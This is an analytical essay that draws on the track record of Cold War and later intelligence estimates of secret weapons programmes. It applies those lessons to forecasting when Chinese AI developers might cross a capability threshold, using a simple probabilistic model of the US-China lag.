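The CIA's forecasts of a Soviet atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these forecasts through the agency's papers. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, they doubted that the Soviet Union could produce one before 1953. The July 1948 memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date.

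The analysts expected to wait five years, but the test came after 14 months. They repeated the mid-1953 date five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, they repeated it again more than three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced that it had taken place. Others were further off, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project and expected the Soviets to need 20 years (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*).

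The analysts' main mistake was to conclude that the Soviet programme was severely short of uranium. Soviet ore was indeed poor, often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, compared with 50 per cent or more for the ore that the United States and Britain controlled. Western export controls also kept equipment out. But the analysts didn't know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

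The analysts had a clue that their estimate of Soviet uranium ore was too low. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947, it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers later showed calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant. That much calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month, a rate that would have used up all the uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had in less than four years. The analysts decided that a programme of that size was impossible instead of revising their estimate of the ore.

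Estimates of Chinese AI could go wrong in the same way. If a Chinese model is much better than the chip count seems to allow, the count may be too low, or the developer may have found a way to manage with fewer chips.

The analysts also based an estimate on the pace of the American project. In June 1947, they thought the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after first running theirs, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit. Even this earliest date was four months too late. The analysts had not allowed for espionage, captured German scientists or the Soviets' knowledge that a bomb would work.

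A decade later, American experience led analysts to overestimate the Soviet missile programme. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) explains that predictions of Soviet production reaching 500 missiles a year rested on what American industry could do. The Soviet Union probably could have built far more missiles than it did, but it chose not to mass-produce its first, clumsy model. Analysts in 1960 had treated industrial capacity as output, whereas in 1949 they had treated a shortage as a barrier. Satellite photographs then showed how few missiles there were, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

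### Weapons work inside civilian industry

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Soon afterwards, it began a huge secret expansion of its weapons work under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Western governments didn't grasp the scale of the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

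This case resembles AI more closely than the bomb does. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can look the same from above as one that grows them for weapons, much as a data centre looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, so knowledge of the programme depended almost entirely on someone inside deciding to talk.

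In 1983, the CIA judged that Iraq's chance of building a nuclear weapon by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor soon. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the agency wrongly assumed that Iraq would work through a civilian energy programme. Iraq was instead learning to enrich uranium, which needs no reactor, partly with a type of machine that the Americans had abandoned after the Second World War. Outsiders learned the extent of this work only because Iraq invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors.

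An AI analyst who watches only for one enormous training run could make the same mistake.

### Iraq in 2002

After missing a real programme in Iraq, the agencies came to believe in one that didn't exist. The October 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its banned weapons programmes. *National Intelligence Estimates* reports that in July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting.

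One argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said they were "only really suited" to a nuclear programme. According to declassified reports described by the Wilson Center, the Defense Intelligence Agency also thought the tubes matched earlier Iraqi centrifuge designs. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and they were right.

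Saddam Hussein contributed to the error by being deliberately unclear about whether he still had banned weapons, because he wanted Iran to believe that he might. But analysts also had little recent information after inspectors left in 1998, so the estimate's high confidence was based largely on what Iraq had done before 1991.

### How often estimates are wrong

Famous failures are a biased sample, because inquiries and journalists rarely investigate estimates that turned out to be right. Researchers have therefore also tried to count successes.

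In *Misunderestimation* (2006), the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted nuclear weapons. They found that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, puts the number of overestimates at nine of the 16. Montgomery and Mount attribute this pattern mainly to existing policy towards each country, which influenced analysts' conclusions, and less to culture, organisations and institutions.

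Alex Bollfrass found almost the reverse. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates from the Cold War were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong about half the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

Miller (2021) looked at close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the agencies had learned from their early failures.

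These results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Montgomery and Mount counted countries that had tried to get the bomb, while Miller counted individual assessments, many of them about countries that never tried. An agency can have a high success rate overall and still do badly on the cases that matter most. If it assesses 20 countries, two of which have secret programmes, and reports that none of them does, it is right 90 per cent of the time but misses both programmes.

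The agencies also seem better at predicting whether something will happen than when. American analysts predicted for decades that North Korea would get long-range nuclear missiles. But early in 2017 they reportedly told President Trump that he had at least four years to stop it from building one that could hit an American city. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile that July and what was probably a hydrogen bomb in September. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides* ranks the misjudged timing among the most significant American intelligence failures.

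Britain also had trouble estimating India's nuclear progress. In 1969, its Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*. India tested a device five years and four months later. The committee had promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, though it acknowledged that India could secretly prepare a test that was only a demonstration. Ministers received no warning. The study also found that more information alone didn't make estimates more accurate.

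Analysts can also easily confuse capability with intention. The American estimate *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) examined eight countries that might build nuclear weapons: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. Only the first three did. The other five had the wealth and technology to build them but decided not to.

Because the studies disagree about the direction of the typical error, a government can widen the range of its forecast but can't correct it by adding or subtracting a few months. In 1948, the analysts expected the Soviet bomb to take about four times as long as it did. If a forecast today were wrong by the same proportion, a development expected in 12 months would arrive in three.

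### How long secret programmes stayed hidden

| Programme | Began | What outsiders learned, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons expansion | About 1973 | Scale in 1989, after about 16 years |
| Israeli reactor | Late 1950s | Weapons programme after a few years |
| North Korean reactor | 1980 | Construction in 1982; suitability for plutonium in 1984; weapons purpose in 1989 |
| Iraqi enrichment | After June 1981 | Extent in 1991, after about 10 years |
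| Iranian centrifuges | 1985 | Main plant in 2002, after about 17 years |

The North Korean case shows why a single date of discovery can be misleading. American intelligence noticed the reactor's construction two years after it began, took another two years to recognise that the reactor was suited to making plutonium, and was not convinced until 1989 that North Korea wanted a bomb. By the time the United States could organise international pressure in 1992, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Analysts could discover a foreign AI project in similar stages. They might photograph the building early, take longer to learn that it held AI chips, and realise only much later what the chips were being used to train.

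The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average, because nobody can list the programmes that are still secret. Small facilities are also harder to detect. Gas centrifuges, for example, enrich uranium in small, unremarkable buildings. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* cites a historical study by Kemp (2014), which found that most countries that developed centrifuges by themselves did so without detection.

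Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under basic nuclear safeguards, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It also finds that even inspectors with stronger powers depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. But states that succeed in building a bomb have reasons to announce it, such as deterrence and prestige, so few completed programmes are likely to be unknown. The sponsors of a covert AI project, by contrast, might prefer to use the model quietly.

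### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the company's app topped Apple's American download chart and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the release had caught American intelligence agencies off guard, according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

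Much of what shocked people was already public. DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the first export controls. In May 2024, DeepSeek started a price war among Chinese AI providers with a cheap and capable model. On 20 November, it released a preview of R1 and published scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics tests. In late December, it released V3, the model it used to make R1, with a long technical paper.

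That paper was also the source of the cost figure that alarmed investors. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The paper made clear that this figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. The figure was also for V3, not R1. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on all of those things. DeepSeek's efficiency gain was considerable but much smaller than this comparison implied.

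It was more reasonable to be surprised by R1's ability. In May 2024, Chinese models were 14 months behind American ones by Epoch AI's measure. Anyone who expected that lag to continue would have predicted that a Chinese model would match o1-preview in November 2025, and R1 arrived ten months before that. But an attentive analyst would have had two months' notice from the preview of R1 in November 2024.

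R1 surprised people mostly because they hadn't been paying attention, and partly because of its capability. Its cost surprised them mainly because they misread a number. Warner said the agencies had been doing a "crappy job" of tracking Chinese progress and that their penetration of Chinese technology companies was still quite low. He didn't explain exactly what they had missed, and their classified assessments may have been better than their public reputation. More spies might help with the next unreleased model, but assigning a few specialists to read DeepSeek's papers and try its November preview would have prevented most of the shock over R1.

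Lack of attention is an old problem. The CIA office that forecast the Soviet bomb wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but none was devoted to the bomb.

### Who gains from a frightening or a reassuring rival

In 1961, the American armed services disagreed about how many missile launchers the Soviets had, and each service's estimate suited its budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted money for missiles and bombers, thought the Soviets had well over 100. The Army and Navy, which were competing for the same money, correctly thought the Soviets had only a few.

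A foreign government can also exaggerate its capabilities. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which made the missile gap more believable and helped him conceal how weak his force was.

The incentives are more complicated with AI. American developers that want export controls, government contracts or lighter regulation can benefit from alarming estimates of China's capabilities, as can agencies that want larger budgets. Reassuring estimates benefit officials who want to show that their policy is working, companies that want to sell chips to China, and people who want American developers to slow down. Chinese developers may want to look strong to investors but weak to the officials who write export controls.

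A claim can be true even when someone has a motive for making it. Montgomery's main example of policy distorting intelligence was North Korea, where American warnings about a uranium enrichment programme grew more ominous as relations worsened after 2001. Koch's 2010 article calls that assessment dubious. In November of that year, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern plant with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The agencies may have exaggerated the programme in their earlier warnings, but it did exist.

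Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argued in December 2026 that American fear of China is more a psychological problem than a capability problem. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and generalise from a few examples.

Her examples include talent, electricity and data. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American ones in 2025, although prominent researchers have returned to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Chinese-language material makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so developers in both countries train largely on the same Western internet. The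 electricity argument closely resembles the missile-gap error, in which analysts also mistook general industrial strength for a specific military strength.

The contrary view is that officials should assume the best Chinese work is hidden. Qian relies on evaluations of released models, which would miss a covert project. American companies have shown that a developer can keep a much stronger model to itself. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that there is a huge gap in American understanding of how far China has used DeepSeek's models for military and intelligence purposes. The Soviet biological programme and Iraq before 1991 also show that a lack of evidence can be falsely reassuring.

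One mistake may also be more harmful than the other. If failing to prepare for a real project would do nine times as much harm as preparing for an imaginary one, a government should prepare whenever it thinks the chance of a real one is above 10 per cent. That is a good argument for cheap precautions such as repairing hospital software, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate of that chance. The argument also fails for dangerous responses to a hidden Chinese project, such as racing to build a more dangerous model first, which could cause the disaster that officials are trying to prevent.

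The assumption that a rival hides its best work is almost impossible to disprove. In 1976, a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have done so secretly. If analysts treat both evidence and its absence as signs of a covert project, more intelligence can't improve their estimate.

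### Remedies and the evidence for them

Montgomery's most important recommendation is to separate intelligence work from policy. For AI, this would also mean separating the people who assess foreign models from those who build or promote domestic ones. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar separation for a future government-run AI project, in which the team that measures risks would be independent of the people who manage those risks. But it also puts the body that tracks foreign AI inside the project. That body's staff might find it awkward to report that the rival is far behind and that the project doesn't need to hurry.

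Full separation would deprive estimators of knowledge that builders have and other analysts don't. In the dispute over Iraq's tubes, the department with experience of building centrifuges gave the better answer. But technical experience misled the Manhattan Project veterans who forecast the Soviet bomb. Builders should therefore contribute evidence and objections without controlling the final estimate.

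How an agency organises its experts may also affect how accurate its estimates are. Houghton argues that American intelligence assessed the German bomb project well because Groves controlled the whole intelligence effort, and assessed the Soviet one badly because no one was in overall control. Other historians dispute this in a roundtable that Jackson introduces. The Soviet Union was also much harder to spy on than Germany, which the Allies were invading at the time.

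Competing analyses have a mixed record. The Army and Navy were right to dissent on Soviet missiles in 1961, as was the Energy Department on Iraq's aluminium tubes. Team B, the outside panel that reassessed Soviet forces in 1976, was mostly wrong. For example, it predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the true number. Its alarming conclusions were predictable because the officials who set it up had chosen members who already thought the CIA was too complacent. A rival team is more useful if its members disagree with one another at the start.

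Outside critics don't necessarily balance each other either. In 1995, US intelligence agencies judged that no new country would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* recounts heavy criticism of that estimate for playing down missile threats. The agencies produced a more alarming estimate in 1999, and an expert at the Carnegie Endowment (2000) objected that it made known programmes look more immediate than before. The 1995 judgment turned out to be right, since North Korea didn't test such a missile until 2017.

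Scoring past forecasts has better support. One failed prediction proves little, because an event with a 70 per cent chance of happening still has a 30 per cent chance of not happening. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes the standard solution, which is to collect all the predictions that gave a 70 per cent chance and check whether about 70 per cent of them came true.

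A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)^2,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an analyst gives a 90 per cent chance to a series of events, and 60 per cent of them happen. The score is 0.6 × 0.1^2 + 0.4 × 0.9^2 = 0.33. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, so this analyst's confidence made the forecasts worse than useless.

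Scoring forecasts requires numerical probabilities, which many analysts avoid. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded the probabilities in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the broad categories that expressions such as "likely" represent, and found that this made the forecasts consistently less accurate. Miller found that analysts improved after early failures, which suggests that feedback also helps, though he studied only one decade and the agencies changed in other ways during it.

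Intelligence can be judged by its accuracy, but Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, adds two other tests that agencies use, which are whether the analysts followed proper methods and whether the product made a difference to a decision. None of the three is perfect. For example, a warning of a cyberattack may look like a false alarm afterwards because it led a hospital to repair its software.

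### How AI differs from the weapons cases

Forecasters of the Soviet bomb waited almost three years to learn that they were wrong. Chinese companies release a new leading model every few months, so an agency could practise by making hundreds of small predictions about foreign AI and scoring them within a year. For example, it could estimate the probability that a Chinese open-weight model will exceed a certain score on ExploitBench by the end of March. This practice would help less with judging covert projects, whose results nobody publishes.

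The developers are also private companies that openly say they are trying to build more powerful AI. In the nuclear cases, much of the work was guessing whether a government wanted a bomb at all, which Miller found American analysts did well. With AI, analysts mostly have to judge how fast developers are progressing, and the record on that is worse. Chinese developers also repeatedly get an advantage like the one the Soviets had in 1949. Each time an American company releases a stronger model, they learn that such a model is possible and can study its answers.

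After the Soviet test, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, which proved within weeks that a bomb had exploded. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses this case to argue that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to gauge, because a model that crosses a capability threshold leaves nothing in the air to collect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise judges AI research harder to detect than its historical counterparts, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips.

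The largest difference between nuclear and AI programmes is how long they take. American intelligence noticed North Korea's reactor two years after construction began, and the country's first nuclear test came 24 years after that, in 2006. Chinese models are probably four to ten months behind American ones. If analysts took two years to notice a covert AI project, it could by then have gone from well behind the frontier to well past today's most dangerous models.

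## Forecasts and models of a threshold crossed abroad

A government can use an estimate of the lag to calculate the probability that a foreign developer will cross a capability threshold first. The inputs are too uncertain for the exact answer to be reliable, but the calculation shows which uncertainties matter most and how a slowdown at home would change that probability.

### A model of the lag

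Let L be the number of months between the leading home developer crossing a threshold and a foreign developer crossing it. L is negative if the foreign developer crosses first. Nobody knows L in advance, so the analyst gives it a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the possible values spread around the mean. If the values follow a bell curve,

chance that the foreign developer crosses first = Φ(−μ / σ),

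where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. A mean lag of 7 months and a standard deviation of 3 are therefore reasonable assumptions for illustration, and they give China about a 1 per cent chance of crossing the threshold first. All the probabilities calculated from them below are also only illustrative.

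That 1 per cent ignores uncertainty about unreleased models. If this uncertainty is just as large and independent, the total standard deviation becomes √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 months, and the chance rises to about 5 per cent. The increase comes entirely from the added uncertainty, since both calculations assume the same Chinese progress.

A six-month slowdown at home, with no reaction abroad, cuts the mean lag to one month:

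| Slowdown at home | Chance that the foreign developer crosses first |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 month | 8% |
| 3 months | 17% |
| 6 months | 41% |
| 7 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 88% |

Without any slowdown, the chance that the foreign developer crosses no later than a year after the home developer is also about 88 per cent. So a government that doesn't slow its developers should expect that its own country will probably cross first and that a foreign crossing will follow soon afterwards. In this simple model, slowing down at home changes the order only by delaying the home crossing, and doesn't make the foreign crossing happen any earlier.

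The mean American lead of 7 months may be too low, because American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason. A mean of 9 months would lower the chance of a foreign developer crossing the threshold first to 2 per cent, or to 24 per cent with a six-month American slowdown.

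The bell curve is another assumption. The table below compares it with two lopsided distributions (shifted gamma distributions with skewness of +1 and −1) that have the same mean and standard deviation. The first allows for a few very long lags, and the second for a few cases in which the foreign developer is much closer than expected or already ahead.

| | Bell curve | A few very long lags | A few nasty surprises |
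|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer first, no slowdown | 5% | 0.6% | 7% |
| Foreign developer first, six-month slowdown | 41% | 47% | 35% |
| Foreign crossing by a year after the home crossing | 88% | 88% | 92% |

The 88 per cent figure hardly depends on the choice of distribution, but the 5 per cent figure could be more than ten times higher under one distribution than under another. A few years of data can't show which distribution is right. The measured lags fit the "very long lags" version, since the maximum of 14 is much further from the average than the minimum of 4. They contain no information about covert projects, which would be a nasty surprise.

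### Theft

The model assumes that the foreign developer has to build its own model. A spy service could instead steal the home developer's weights. A theft just after the home crossing would not make the foreign country first, but it may give that country the ability almost at once. In the basic model, the chance of a foreign crossing by three months after the home one is 17 per cent. Adding an independent 20 per cent chance of a successful theft in those three months raises the chance that the foreign country has the ability by then to 34 per cent.

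An earlier theft, before anyone has crossed the threshold, can also change who crosses first. If the thief takes the best unreleased model and this cuts its mean lag to one month, its chance of crossing first rises from 5 to 41 per cent. If the chance of such a theft is 20 per cent, the overall chance of crossing first is about 12 per cent (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 41).

Nobody has good evidence for the 20 per cent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes RAND's scale of five security levels, the highest of which must withstand spy organisations with more than a thousand staff. A model's weights may fill terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said that developers cannot connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*,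 writes that American companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state, which makes their lead "functionally illusory".

That claim is too strong for a country short of chips. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said of distillation that "you can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen", in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. If China stole training methods, it would still have to do a long training run, but if it stole the weights, it would need only enough chips to run the model, and it has those.

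### Breakthroughs and several developers

A foreign developer could also find a much better training method and keep it secret. If the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, then

months gained = 12 × ln(improvement in efficiency) / ln 9.

A 3.6-fold improvement would therefore close a seven-month gap. If the foreign developer has a 10 per cent chance of making such a discovery, and would then be level with the home developer, its chance of crossing the threshold first rises from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

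This works only if the breakthrough stays secret, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives reasons to doubt that it would. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put more effort into copying it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Leaks like these have mostly helped China so far, because most of the breakthroughs were American. ChinaTalk also cites an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that there is no particular reason to expect developers with little computing power to find better algorithms faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

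If there are n foreign developers, and developer i has a chance p_i of crossing before the home country,

chance that at least one crosses first = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

If five developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 23 per cent. This is probably much too high for five Chinese companies, which are short of the same chips and learn from the same American models, so they will tend to be early or late together. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 5 per cent. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is also the lag of the best Chinese model at each date, so using it for every company would count the same success several times. The formula is more useful for adding developers in other countries, or a covert project with its own staff and chips.

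### Research done by AI

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could widen or shrink the lag. Suppose the home developer is 12 months of normal progress from a threshold and the foreign developer is 19. The 1.7-fold acceleration in the table is a recent estimate for Anthropic.

| Who moves 1.7 times as fast | Home crosses after | Foreign crosses after | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | 19 months | 7 months |
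| Home only | 7 months | 19 months | 12 months |
| Both | 7 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| Foreign only | 12 months | 11 months | −1 month |

The leader should benefit first, because it has better AI systems to do research and more chips to run them on. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. If their AI systems were equally able, this might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. Research speed grows more slowly than computing power because some steps have to wait for others.

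But the lag could shrink to four months if Chinese developers get similar help from AI, for instance from American models or good open-weight ones. If both sides speed up equally, the uncertainty about L shrinks along with its mean, so China's chance of crossing first stays at 5 per cent. A six-month slowdown at home, however, would raise that chance to 77 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without the speed-up, because Chinese developers working at 1.7 times the normal pace would make ten months of normal progress in those six months.

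The bottom row describes a country that restricts the use of AI in its own research while a rival does not. This is the least likely scenario at present, because the rival would need to get the full acceleration from weaker models. It becomes more likely if the rival steals a strong model.

### A country with no frontier developer

For India or Germany, the chance that a foreign country crosses first is close to 100 per cent, but the date and the amount of warning are uncertain. The date depends mostly on the United States. If China has only a 5 per cent chance of crossing first, an analyst in Berlin who wants to know when the danger begins should spend more time studying companies in San Francisco than those in Beijing.

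If American companies guard a dangerous model carefully and a Chinese company later publishes the weights of an equally capable one, the lag, L, is roughly the time these countries have to prepare for attackers who use it freely. With the same illustrative numbers, an Indian hospital network that needs six months for repairs has a 59 per cent chance of finishing in time if it starts on the day of the American crossing. Starting two months earlier raises the chance to 76 per cent, about as much as two more months of lag would, and starting two months later lowers it to 41 per cent.

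### Published forecasts

The most detailed recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026), in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI systems alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

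The forecast rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI and compare several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
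| Extrapolation of how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and thinks some people are overreacting.

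These dates are for the leading company, which is American. If it crossed the threshold in October 2027, lags of 4, 7 and 12 months would put the Chinese crossing in February, May and October 2028. The uncertainty about the American date is larger than the lag, so forecasting when China will cross requires forecasting American progress first.

Experts surveyed in 2023 expected much slower progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey from that year in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The experts answered long before the acceleration that METR measured, so part of the 20-year gap between 2027 and 2047 may reflect outdated information.

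Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording a question, without changing the definition, can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. People who work in the same organisation and look at the same data also reach very different conclusions. Too few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to know whose method works best. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, and asking how each possible decision would change the outcome.

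In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States in AI by 2030. Its analysts compared the two countries' funding, regulation, talent, models, computing power and adoption of AI, and found no area in which China clearly led.

This judgement is weaker than it may sound. The American intelligence standard defines "unlikely" as a 20 to 45 per cent chance, although Recorded Future may use the word differently. The company also thought that Chinese models might outperform American ones at times. A country could cross a dangerous threshold during a one-month lead in 2028, even though such a short lead wouldn't count as overtaking sustainably.

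### How earlier forecasts have done

Recorded Future put the lag at three to six months in May 2025 and said it was shortening. By Epoch AI's measure, it was about eight months at the end of that year and still growing. The two used different tests, so the second estimate doesn't prove the first wrong, but the lag did not keep shrinking as Recorded Future implied it would.

Announcements that the gap has closed have been less accurate. On 17 July 2026, before Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the American lead might have collapsed. The joint British and American tests soon showed that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading models at developing attacks.

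Forecasts based on computing power have tended to overestimate the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a 10-fold American advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. The Institute for Progress estimated 13 months, about twice the lag that testers measure.

A forecaster who had repeated Epoch AI's seven-month average would have come within three months of every 2026 estimate from government testers and independent researchers. That is a good record for a simple method. But the method would have failed badly in May 2024, when the lag was 14 months and DeepSeek's R1 was only eight months away. It would also give no warning of a theft or a secret breakthrough.

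Forecasts of the leader's progress have been too slow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, at the time gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He gave a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied in November.

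All three updates in 2026 moved towards earlier dates. If forecasters were using their evidence fully, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, but they suggest that the group was reacting too slowly, as Zvi also argues. The group could now be overcorrecting, since the November change depends heavily on one report about one company.

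### How far the lead allows a slowdown

Amodei argues in his September essay that if democracies slow down by more than the American lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This treats the lead as a known quantity. In the lag model, using up the whole seven months leaves a 50 per cent chance that China crosses the threshold first, which a government could consider far too high.

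The longest acceptable slowdown depends on how much risk the government will accept:

longest slowdown = μ − zσ,

where z is 1.64 for a 5 per cent risk, 1.28 for 10 per cent, 0.84 for 20 per cent and zero for 50 per cent. With a mean lag of 7 months, this gives:

| Accepted chance that China crosses first | Longest slowdown if σ is 4.2 months | Longest slowdown if σ is 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 2.1 months |
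| 10% | 1.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 20% | 3.4 months | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 7 months |

The right-hand column describes a government that has learned enough about unreleased models to remove that uncertainty and has found that the mean is still 7. At a 10 per cent risk, this knowledge doubles the time the government can spend on safety. Export controls would have to lengthen the lag by 1.6 months to do the same. Better intelligence could also reveal that the lead is shorter than people thought, which the government would want to know before slowing down.

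Real proposals would use up much less than six months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled how long several measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Two are waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. The right-hand column adds Lifland's delays to the lag model, assuming China doesn't slow down.

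| Measure | Delay | Chance that China crosses first |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | 5% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher | 6% |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher | 12% |
| The same waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months for AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | 20% to 32% |

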